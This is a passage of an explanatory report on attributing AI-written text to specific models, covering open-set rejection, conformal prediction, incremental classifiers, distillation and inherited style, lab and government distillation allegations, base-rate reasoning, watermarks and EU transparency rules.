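All the tests above were closed-set. The usual way to allow for an unknown source is to set a rejection threshold and return "none of these" when confidence in the best candidate falls below it.

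Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, tested this on books averaging 49,000 words, written by ten recent models. They left one model at a time out of the training data. They set each method's threshold on a few separate books and used the same one in every test, because an investigator doesn't know in advance whether the source is familiar. The table shows F1 scores for methods that had at least ten training books per model.

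| Method | Known models | Known models, new genres | Unknown models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| N-grams | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Shetty and colleagues' TRACE runs GPT-2 over a book and computes the entropy of GPT-2's prediction at each token. It plots each value against the one before, smooths the points into a map, and picks the model whose reference map is most similar. TRACE thus applies a distance rule to confidence information. On known models it scored 0.91, while a simple entropy baseline scored 0.33, so statistics from an outside model can work well if the method keeps them in order and the text is long enough. Adapting TRACE to texts under 10,000 tokens remains unsolved.

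The ranking on unknown models is uncertain. Across three random splits of the data, the scores of N-grams, DeTeCtive and TRACE had standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.35. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to 928 books by five models in six languages. With plentiful training data, n-grams handled unknown models best in five of the languages. Extra training data made a multilingual neural classifier worse at this in Italian, Chinese and English. Greco and colleagues suspect that the classifier became overconfident and assigned unfamiliar texts to known models.

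In both studies, unknown models generally caused larger losses than new genres. The two are also hard to separate with a threshold, because an unfamiliar genre can lower a method's confidence just as an unfamiliar source can. A threshold high enough to reject most texts by unknown models also rejects some by known ones. For new versions, the correct result depends on how the candidates are defined. If they are exact models, a method whose only Claude samples are from Opus 4.6 should reject a text by Opus 5, but if they are families, it should attribute the text to Claude.

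Armstrong used AUC, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, to measure how well a score separates known from unknown sources. When one of the seven models was left out of training, the AUC ranged from 77.0% to 99.2%, depending on the model. For five other models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, it ranged from 97.1% to 99.3%. Unknown sources are therefore often detectable, but an investigator cannot assume that a new one will be.

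### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one calculated from texts of known origin. The result is a set of possible sources, which may contain one candidate, several or none. A common version has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on *n* texts that played no part in its training, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability assigned to its true source.
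2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores, and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new text, list every candidate whose score, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 texts and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80. The set then includes every candidate with a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier gives model A 90%, the set contains only A. If it gives A 70% and B 25%, the set contains both, and the investigator should not name either. If it spreads its probability over eight candidates and none gets 20%, the set is empty.

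The set will contain the true source at least 95% of the time, even if the classifier is poor. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) explains that this holds when the new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, as it is if all the texts are drawn independently from the same population. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies the same calculation to detection, using human texts for calibration to limit the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags.

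For attribution, the guarantee is an average over all texts, so more than 5% of the texts attributed to a particular model may be misattributed. The guarantee also fails when the true source is not a candidate, because no set can then contain it.

Armstrong applied the method to seven models and a human class with α = 5%, and counted a source as named when the set had exactly one member. The table gives percentages of all texts.

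| Version of the text | True source in the set | One source named | Wrong source named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 94.7 | 0.4 |
| Translated and translated back | 72.3 | 72.7 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrased | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Rewritten to hide the source | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Rewritten in another style | 13.8 | 54.7 | 40.8 |

On original texts, the sets come close to the promised 95% coverage. Rewriting breaks the exchangeability condition, and coverage falls sharply. This is fairly harmless after a paraphrase, because the method nearly always leaves the text unattributed. After a change of style, it still attributes more than half of the texts to a single source, and about three quarters of those attributions are wrong. It attributes 85.7% of the worst-affected model's texts to a single wrong source. The guarantee therefore fails when an investigator would most want it, and the output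 does not show that it has failed.

### Adding new models without starting again

Once someone identifies an unknown source, the operator has to train the method to recognise it. Retraining on all the texts, old and new, takes time, and licences or privacy rules may have forced the operator to delete the old ones. Training only on the new model's texts tends to make the method worse at recognising the old models, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. ATLAS keeps a separate update for each family, so training one more update might be enough to add a family, but Ko and colleagues leave new families to future work.

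RidgeFT avoids forgetting by freezing the encoder after its initial training. It then scales down the directions in which texts from the same source vary most, because these tend to reflect topic or length, and expands each text's vector into 4,096 random combinations of its features. Finally, it fits a linear classifier to these combinations by ridge regression, which keeps the weights small while bringing the output close to 1 for the right source and 0 for the others.

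This fit can be updated in the same way as a running average, which needs only a total and a count. For each source *c*, RidgeFT stores the number of texts *N*_c, the sum *q*_c of their vectors *z*, and the sum *A*_c of the products *zz*ᵀ. The weights are then

*W* = (Σ_c ω_c *A*_c + λ*I*)⁻¹ *B*

Here column *c* of *B* is ω_c *q*_c, λ controls how strongly the fit favours small weights, and *I* is the identity matrix. The factor ω_c is roughly proportional to 1/*N*_c, so a source with many texts does not dominate. Adding a model means computing its three quantities and solving the equation again, which took a few seconds in a test where full retraining took about 50 minutes.

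RidgeFT started with five sources and then added a sixth. Its average F1 score across all six was 0.886, about 0.04 above the best competing method. It scored 0.902 on the original sources and 0.804 on the new one.

Sun, Liao and colleagues also ran a rare comparison that changes only the scoring rule. On the same frozen vectors, the nearest-centroid rule scored 0.788 overall and 0.495 on a newly added model, while ridge regression scored 0.887 and 0.844. Ridge regression probably did better because trained classifiers can give less weight to features that vary without helping to identify the source. Rescaling and expanding the vectors before applying the centroid rule raised its overall score to 0.854, which supports this explanation. A distance-based method can therefore do badly on a new model even when the vectors contain the information needed to identify it.

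The frozen encoder itself eventually limits attribution. As the number of sources grew from 6 to 18, RidgeFT's score fell from 0.965 to 0.779, and a nearest-centroid method's score on the same encoder fell from 0.943 to 0.290. A later model may differ from the others in ways the encoder never learned to represent, and no rule applied afterwards can recover those differences. Sun, Liao and colleagues therefore suggest retraining the encoder from time to time, with quick updates in between.

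## What does attribution show when one model was trained on another's output?

Attribution can show which model's writing a text resembles, but that model may not have written it. In distillation, developers train a student model on text generated by a teacher model. The student then writes with some of the teacher's habits, so its text may resemble the teacher's more than any other model's. Such a resemblance doesn't prove that distillation took place.

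### How a student inherits a style

Training a student model on a teacher's text raises the probabilities the student gives to the teacher's tokens. The average loss is the cross-entropy *H*(teacher, student). Because the teacher's own entropy is fixed, the student can lower this loss only by moving its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss applies to content and style alike, so a student that learns to solve equations from a teacher's worked answers also learns how the teacher opens an answer and punctuates it.

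Suppose that model A from the earlier three-token example, with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), is the student before distillation, and model B, with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), is its teacher. If training moves the student three quarters of the way to B, its probabilities become (0.5, 0.3625, 0.1375). Text by the trained student then averages 1.500 bits per token under A, 1.436 under B and 1.424 under the trained student itself.

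If only A and B are candidates, a likelihood comparison picks B, the student's teacher, even though the student wrote the text. Adding the student as a candidate gives the right answer on average, but its lead over B is only 0.012 bits per token. The comparison would still choose B for about a quarter of the student's 100-token texts and about 3% of its 1,000-token texts.

### Recovering a known teacher

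Ko and colleagues tested whether ATLAS, their likelihood-based method, can identify a teacher. They chose six public models whose documentation names a teacher from the GPT, Claude or Gemini family, and had each write one text for each of 1,997 prompts. For this test, ATLAS learned only those three families and used average log-likelihoods without clipping. It scored each text as follows:

1. Compute the average log-likelihood per token under each family's condition.
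2. Subtract the average log-likelihood under the frozen backbone, the open model without any family's adaptation. The difference is the family's gain, which measures how much better the text can be predicted after learning that family's writing.
3. Standardise each gain, using its mean and standard deviation on texts from two unrelated families, Mistral and Llama.
4. Pick the family with the highest standardised gain.

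Standardising matters because a condition may help predict almost any polished AI prose. Suppose a text has a gain of 0.30 for GPT and 0.34 for Claude. If Mistral and Llama texts average 0.10 for GPT and 0.28 for Claude, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for both, the standardised gains are 2.0 and 0.6. The method picks GPT, because the Claude condition helps nearly as much with texts that have no connection to Claude.

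For all six students, the true teacher's family received the largest share of texts:

| Student's base model | Stated teacher | Texts attributed to the teacher's family | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude Opus | 76.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0% | 0.6% |
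| Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3% | 1.5% |

Random guessing would get all six right about once in 729 attempts. The base models don't explain the result either. Two students built on Qwen3 8B were attributed to different families because they had different teachers.

The test conditions favoured ATLAS, though. It had been trained on texts by GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the stated teachers of two students, and on the same kinds of prompts. Each student's shares were also calculated from nearly 2,000 texts. A single text is much weaker evidence, since ATLAS attributed 30.6% of the texts by one of Gemini's students to GPT.

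### The rejection rate and deployed models

The method always picks one of the three families, so Ko and colleagues also report a rejection rate, the share of texts for which all three gains are negative. For these texts, the backbone predicts better without any of the adaptations. In two comparison models with no reported distillation from the three families, the rejection rate was 68.2% (Falcon3 7B) and 74.6% (Granite 3.0 8B). The method assigned no more than 44% of either model's texts to any one family.

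They then applied the method to deployed models whose developers had not reported a teacher. The table gives the percentage of texts attributed to each family for some of these models.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
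| MiniMax M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

The rejection rate was at most 0.4% for every model in this table. Such a low rate is not a sign of distillation, because most students with known teachers had higher rates. It shows that a text has something in common with current GPT, Claude or Gemini prose, but that may only be the polish of a recent large model. Both comparison models are small and date from 2024, so they cannot rule this out. A better comparison would be a recent large model shown to have been trained without text from other models, but such a model may not exist.

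The family shares are also hard to interpret. ATLAS attributed four further open-weight models, each from a different developer, mainly to GPT, with shares of 59.2% to 72.6%. All four may have been trained on GPT's output, directly or indirectly, or GPT may simply be the nearest of three options for models that resemble none of them closely. Claude's shares could be inflated too, since the five-family version of ATLAS attributed about a third of texts by newer Gemini versions to Claude. Standardising may reduce that bias, but Ko and colleagues don't report how accurate the three-family version is on newer models.

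### Separating students from their teachers

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* provides evidence that student models remain distinguishable from their teachers. For each of three teacher–student pairs, the study trained a classifier on answers from both models. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Teacher and student | Length, layout and punctuation only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 66.7% | 74.6% |
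| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The Mistral pair differed so much in the form of its answers that the classifier could separate the two models almost entirely without the wording. The Llama pair was harder to separate, but still easier than Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, two sizes from one release, on which the same method reached 61.4%. Evidently, a model trained on another's output can write less like it than a model from the same release does.

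These results are compatible with those of Ko and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. ATLAS picks the nearest of three outside families, and the student is never a candidate. The classifier has examples from both teacher and student and can use any difference between them. In the three-token example, the trained student is much closer to B than to A but not identical to B, so the first test would match it to B and the second would still distinguish it from B. However, the two studies used different students, so they don't show how easily one could distinguish Claude from, say, the Qwen model that learned from it.

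### Naming the lab without a list of candidates

The study by Desai and colleagues, published in December 2026, put no limit on the answers that its five prompted AI models, the detectors, could give. As noted earlier, the best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, named the exact model for only 10.7% of texts. Accuracy on the lab depended heavily on which lab it was:

| Detector | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from eight other labs |
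|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |

Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on 973 texts from the three large labs. Its accuracy was 99.3% on Anthropic's texts and 100% on those from OpenAI and Google, so it wasn't simply good at recognising Claude. Attribution also worked in languages other than English. On op-eds in seven of them, Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of the large labs' texts.

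Even so, when Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 50.6% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", it was right 38.7% of the time, because it also gave these answers for many texts from other labs. When it named one of the eight other labs, it was right 79.0% of the time. These percentages depend on the mix of texts. The test had 34 writing models, 21 of them from the other eight labs, and a collection with a larger share of texts by Claude and GPT would give higher figures for Anthropic and OpenAI.

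Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, illustrates the difference between identifying which model wrote a text and finding which other model's style is closest. ATLAS found K2.6 most similar to Claude in 85.2% of texts, but Moonshot was not one of its possible answers. In a separate study with different texts, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77.3% of K2.6's texts to Moonshot. The results can both be right, because K2.6 may have a recognisable style of its own that is closer to Claude's than to GPT's or Gemini's.

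The next Moonshot model, Kimi K3, fooled Fable 5.2 completely:

| Moonshot model | Released | Texts for which Fable 5.2 named Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (0905 version) | September 2025 | 57.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77.3% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude. They made the same error with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai). Alibaba's Qwen models changed in a similar way, but towards GPT. Fable 5.2 attributed 89.3% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts to Alibaba, but only 1.3% of Qwen3.8 27B's. It attributed most of Qwen3.8 27B's texts to GPT.

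### Inherited style or an unfamiliar model?

Desai and colleagues consider two explanations for these errors. The new models may write like Claude or GPT, or the detectors may default to a well-known lab when they can't identify the source. Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, a month before K3 came out, so it could not have learned K3's style directly.

Detectors certainly do sometimes fall back on Claude as an answer. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of texts by Kimi K2 to Claude, although its explanations mentioned few of the traits it associates with Claude. For K3, by contrast, the detectors' explanations cite many more of those traits, including dry wit and, in Opus 5.5's case, endings that return to the opening. Still, a model's explanation may rationalise an answer it would have given anyway.

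Desai and colleagues therefore compared the models without using the detectors. They computed Burrows's Delta, the word-frequency distance described earlier, from the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was nearest to another model from its own lab, so the measure works on models of known origin. Among models from other labs, the closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the detectors were responding to style and not only to unfamiliarity.

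The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, apart from Qwen3.8 27B, were 0.21 to 0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model, while earlier models from the same labs were at least 0.27 away. When the researchers split each model's texts into two random halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart. Comparing the new models with this baseline somewhat overstates their similarity to Claude or GPT, because each half has only half the texts and so its averages are noisier. If the 0.2 is all sampling noise, two full sets from one model would be only about 0.14 apart, and the new models would still differ measurably from their nearest Claude or GPT model.

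Recent models from several labs also share a dense style, which could make K3 resemble Claude without any special connection. The researchers measured six signs of this density, such as long strings of nouns, and removed from the other features whatever these signs could predict. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models to a GPT model. The shift towards Claude between K2.6 and K3 shrank to 48% of its original size, so about half of it may reflect a general trend in AI writing. The shifts towards GPT hardly changed.

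### What laboratories and governments allege

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models for distillation since at least late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but allege that the companies broke the providers' terms of use, for instance by reaching the models through resellers that hide where requests come from.

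According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and K3 followed on 16 July. If both the allegation and these dates are right, Moonshot had little more than five weeks to collect and use the data. That would fit a late round of fine-tuning much better than pretraining, and such fine-tuning can change a model's style considerably.

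Other parts of the advisory are too imprecise to use for checking attribution methods. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on its output, but only after the stated period.

AI companies have made similar allegations. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and later added Zhipu and Alibaba. Anthropic dates one Moonshot campaign against Claude to May through July 2026, just before K3's release, and a 17-day Zhipu campaign to June and July, before GLM-5.3's release in August. The accusers compete with the accused, so their reports are not neutral evidence, but the timing fits the detectors' results, in which K3 and GLM-5.3 were the two models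 most often mistaken for Claude.

Elon Musk testified in court in April 2026 that his company xAI, which develops Grok, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Both ATLAS and the prompted detectors attribute most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, which fits his testimony. But xAI released Grok 4.7 five months after he testified, so the testimony doesn't establish how the company trained that model.

### Other routes to the same resemblance

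Two models can resemble each other because they learned from the same data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured such resemblance by giving pairs of models 250 short prompts and recording each model's 20 most likely next tokens. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share 12 tokens contain 28 different tokens, so the score is 12/28, or 0.43. They then subtracted the overlap between answers to unrelated prompts.

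On TokenPrint, models trained separately on identical data scored an average of 0.35, about the same as fine-tuned models and their bases (0.33) and twice as high as models with no documented relationship (0.17). The two highest averages come from only three pairs each, but a further test supports them. Models that three organisations had trained on one public text collection also scored far above unrelated models, even when their tokenizers or architectures differed. TokenPrint needs a model's predictions and can't be applied to a finished text, but its results show that two models can strongly resemble each other when neither learned from the other.

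A model can also pick up another model's style from the web. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems had written 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A developer who collects web pages will therefore also collect text by GPT and Claude, without sending those models a prompt. A model can also learn Claude's style indirectly, from the output of another model that was trained on Claude's. In either case, an attribution method might correctly find that the model resembles Claude, but an accusation that the developer had misused Anthropic's service would be false.

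Even when distillation did occur, the closest match may be a related model other than the one sought. Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base models of five students distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The true base was always among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it was the closest only once. For one student, the closest candidate was another student of R1 with a different base. Similarity also cannot show which of two models was trained on the other's output, so an investigator needs release dates or training records for that.

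A lack of resemblance is equally weak evidence that no distillation took place. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, and reported more exchanges from Alibaba than from any other lab. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed nearly nine in ten texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. If the allegation is true, Qwen3.6 was trained on Claude's output but kept a recognisable style. According to the US advisory, Alibaba mainly targeted software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation, and training on such material may leave few traces in stories and op-eds.

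## When is an attribution strong enough to hold someone accountable?

A statistical attribution can justify an investigation, but for a single text it is rarely enough by itself to hold anyone accountable. It comes closest to meeting that standard when an auditor can collect many outputs from one service. Some accusations, including the distillation claims in the previous section, concern events that text analysis cannot establish.

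### What each use has to prove

Suppose someone posts a fake news report and an investigator wants to know which company's model wrote it. The investigator doesn't need to identify the exact version, but does have to rule out every other plausible source, including unknown models and models that write like the company's, as Kimi K3 writes like Claude. The text may be short, and whoever posted it may have rewritten it, which can mislead even a classifier that is allowed to decline to answer, as Armstrong found. Even a correct answer doesn't make the company responsible. If the model's weights are public, its developer may have had no contact with the person who ran it.

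Checking whether someone used an approved model requires less, because the investigator only has to place the text in one of two groups. Radvand and colleagues give examples of organisations with in-house systems, such as JPMorgan's LLM Suite, Samsung's Gauss and Purdue University's GenAI Studio. An organisation with such a system may also be able to search its records for the text. However, if the same model is available to the public with the same settings, an investigator can't tell from the text whether an employee used the in-house system or the public one. Network records are better evidence of this, which matters when a rule is meant to keep confidential data inside the company.

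An auditor who wants to know which model a service runs has the best conditions for attribution, because they choose the prompts, can repeat them, and know that every output came from the service. They also need only show that the outputs differ from those of the advertised model, which Model Equality Testing checks. A difference may mean only that the provider changed a decoding setting, but it gives the auditor good grounds to ask for an explanation.

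A licence or distillation claim is about how a developer made a model. Pang and colleagues list detecting unauthorised copies as one purpose of attribution, but similar writing is weak evidence of copying. Comparing the two models' internals is a much more direct way to check for copied weights. To prove distillation, the accuser has to show that the developer collected the outputs and trained on them. This requires account records from one company and training records from the other, and an attribution can at most suggest whose records to examine.

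### The model and the person who prompted it

None of these methods identifies the person who prompted the model. If two people send the same prompt to the same model, their texts come from the same distribution, so the wording can't be used to tell them apart. Linking a text to a person requires other evidence, such as account records, a saved conversation or a draft on their computer. If several people share a login, the account record may not show which of them wrote the prompt.

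Yet another person may have published the text, and EU law treats publishers separately from the companies that provide AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers must add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Deployers, who use those systems professionally, must tell readers when a text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control. Whether a newspaper has broken this second rule depends on how it handled the article, not on which model generated it.

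### How many attributions would be right?

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 texts, 100 written by the suspected model and 900 by another model. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, the method wrongly attributes about 9 of the 900 to the suspected model. The number of correct attributions depends on how many of the 100 it identifies. The table uses rates that Li and colleagues measured with decoding maps on maths problems.

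| Rule and comparison | True cases caught | Correct attributions | False attributions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian score, different models | 99.85% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| Distance, independent runs | 19.18% | 19 | 9 | 68% |
| Gaussian score, independent runs | 3.84% | 4 | 9 | 30% |

All three rows have the same false positive rate, but an attribution in the last row is more likely to be wrong than right. Someone told only that the method "has a 1% error rate" would not expect this.

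The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. For an attribution to be more likely right than wrong, the true positive rate must be more than 9 times the false positive rate. For it to be right 95% of the time, the true positive rate must be at least 171 times the false positive rate. A method with a 1% false positive rate can't reach that ratio, because its maximum is 100 even if it catches every true case. It would need a false positive rate below 0.6%.

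The starting odds matter just as much. If the suspected model wrote only one of the 1,000 texts, even the best method in the table would produce about ten false attributions for each correct one. If other evidence gave the suspected model a 50% chance of being the source, the weakest method would be right 79% of the time. An investigator tracing an anonymous post often can't estimate the starting odds well, so they can't say how likely the attribution is to be right.

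The false positive rate is also uncertain. The rate in the table is for one comparison model, and another model or a human writer might trigger false attributions far more often. Radvand and colleagues cite a 2023 study of AI-text detection in which neural detectors classed 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Those detectors are old, but any rate averaged over many writers can hide a much higher rate for some of them.

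Showing that a false positive rate is very low also takes a lot of data. If a method makes no false attributions in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, so supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts without an error.

### Pooling many texts

Weak evidence from single texts can add up if one source wrote them all. Suppose the scores of texts from the suspected model and from the alternative follow bell curves with the same spread, and the centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

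AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For two checkpoints of one training run, Li and colleagues' best AUC on maths problems was 66.9%, which corresponds to *d* = 0.62. Averaging the scores of *n* independent texts leaves the centres where they are but divides the spread by √*n*, so *d* becomes *d*√*n*. With 29 texts it is 3.3, and the AUC rises to 99%.

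At a 1% false positive rate, the averaged score would detect about 84% of batches from the suspected checkpoint, compared with 4% of single texts. Detecting 99% of batches would take about 57 texts per batch.

The bell-curve assumption fits some results better than others. For the checkpoints, it predicts a 4.4% chance of catching a single text at a 1% false positive rate, and the measured rate was 4.7%. For independent runs on the same problems, where the AUC was 81.8%, it predicts 15%, but the Gaussian score caught only 3.8%, perhaps because of the extreme scores discussed earlier. Such scores would also distort an average, so a calculation from the AUC alone would underestimate how many texts an investigator needs.

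Independence is a bigger problem. Texts from one account may share a topic, a prompt template or a human editor, any of which can push all their scores in the same direction. If the scores of any two texts in a batch have a correlation of ρ, then *n* texts are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 29 texts count as fewer than 8, and the AUC is about 89% instead of 99%. More texts help very little, because even an unlimited number counts as only ten, which gives an AUC of 92%.

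The texts may also come from more than one source. If the suspected checkpoint wrote only half of each batch, the AUC for 29 otherwise independent texts falls to about 88%. Worse, an investigator may have grouped the texts because they sounded alike. That similarity then counts a second time, as evidence that they share a source.

A service audit avoids most of these problems because the auditor can vary the prompts and collect as many outputs as the budget allows, but the provider could still switch models between requests. For a set of anonymous posts, someone first has to show that the posts came from the same source.

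### Provider logs, signed metadata and watermarks

Other kinds of evidence can be much stronger, but all of them depend on someone having prepared or kept them.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What an outsider can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical attribution | Nobody, if the candidate models are accessible | The method and its error rates on known texts | Other sources can write similarly |
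| Provider log | The provider, voluntarily or under a court order | Only what the provider discloses | The provider may have deleted it or never kept it |
| Signed metadata | The provider, when it creates the file | The signature, using a public key | Copying the text out of the file removes it |
| Watermark | The provider, during generation and usually again for the check | The result of the provider's detector | Rewriting weakens it, and short texts carry little of it |

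A full log can link an output to a prompt, a time and an account, so it is the only evidence in the table that points towards a person. But an outsider has to trust the provider, which may be the party under suspicion. Not finding the text in the log also proves little if the provider deletes old records or someone has edited the text.

A valid signature shows that whoever controls the private key signed this exact content, but not that the model composed it. If a student writes a paragraph and asks a chatbot to put it into a document, the resulting file may still carry a valid signature.

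An advantage of watermarks is that the operator can calculate the false positive rate from the design, instead of estimating it from sample texts by every possible alternative source. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position in the green-and-red scheme described at the start. Unwatermarked 200-token texts would average 100 green tokens, and if each token is green independently, about one in 75,000 would contain 130 or more. Repeated phrases make the calculation less exact, but a clear surplus of green tokens is still far stronger evidence than a similar style.

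Pang and colleagues describe attribution through embedded marks as deterministic. That fits signed metadata better than text watermarks, whose detection still depends on a threshold. A missing watermark is also inconclusive, since it can mean that a person wrote the text, that someone rewrote the model's output, or that the model never added a mark.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may leave no provider log and can switch off any marking of its output. Statistical attribution may then be the only evidence available, and it is weakest against people who take such precautions.

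### What EU law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's page on the accompanying code of practice. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

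The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says a company that doesn't sign must convince the authorities that its own measures are adequate. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba or xAI (European Commission, 2026).

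Signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark for text in a file that can hold metadata. Text that people can copy and paste freely can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. That watermark is mandatory only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

These rules are mainly about showing that content is AI-generated. The code encourages signatories to record the names of the system and the company, and lets them choose whether to include the model and its version. Even without those names, a mark will often reveal the company, because every signatory must offer a tool for checking whether its own system produced something. The mark is weaker evidence of the company if several companies share a marking tool, as the code permits. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool in turn, but IPTC (2026), a standards body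 for news media, notes that by 2 February 2027 signatories must provide a way to find the right one.

Under one provision of the code, anyone who checks a text can ask for a digitally signed result with a timestamp, an identifier for the tool and a hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. A court could then confirm that the result belongs to the text in question, but it would still need to know how often the tool is wrong. The code allows companies to restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts because the detectors may give "misleading or low-confidence results".

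Under the code, logging is optional and companies can't rely on it alone. If they do log, they must record only outputs, so the log could confirm that a system produced a text without showing who requested it.

Forensic detection, the code's term for methods that look for AI-generated content after someone has stripped its marks, is also optional. The code describes these methods as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. Identifying the exact model is usually harder than detecting that a text is AI-generated, so it is difficult to see why a regulator would accept an unmarked text's style as proof of its source.

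### Lessons from disputes over AI detection

The closest legal cases are disputes over AI-detection scores, although these concern whether a person or an AI wrote the text, not which model did. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York trial court annulled a university's finding that a first-year student had used AI to write an essay. The detection service Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. The student's parents tried two other detectors, and both indicated that a human had written it.

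The judge ordered the university to clear the student's record without deciding which detector was right or whether Turnitin's is accurate in general. Her first reason was an email from the professor who had made the accusation. He wrote that he had expected the university to reach its own decision, and advised the student to tell the integrity office again that he had not used AI. In her view, the email at least undermined the accusation. She also found that the university had denied the student an adviser, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and let the official who issued the finding also handle the appeal.

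The university's rules required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, so the accusation had to be more likely true than not. A score of 100% doesn't establish this by itself. As in the example of the 1,000 texts, the probability that the accusation is true also depends on how often the detector flags human essays and how many students use AI. In a dispute over which model wrote a text, it would also depend on whether the true source was among the candidates.

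Radvand and colleagues report that Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector after noting that the university didn't know how the tool worked, and that Johns Hopkins and the University of Pittsburgh disabled it over false positives. Radvand and colleagues argue that a low false positive rate in tests isn't enough to justify discipline, and that decisions with serious consequences need an explainable method with explicit error guarantees.

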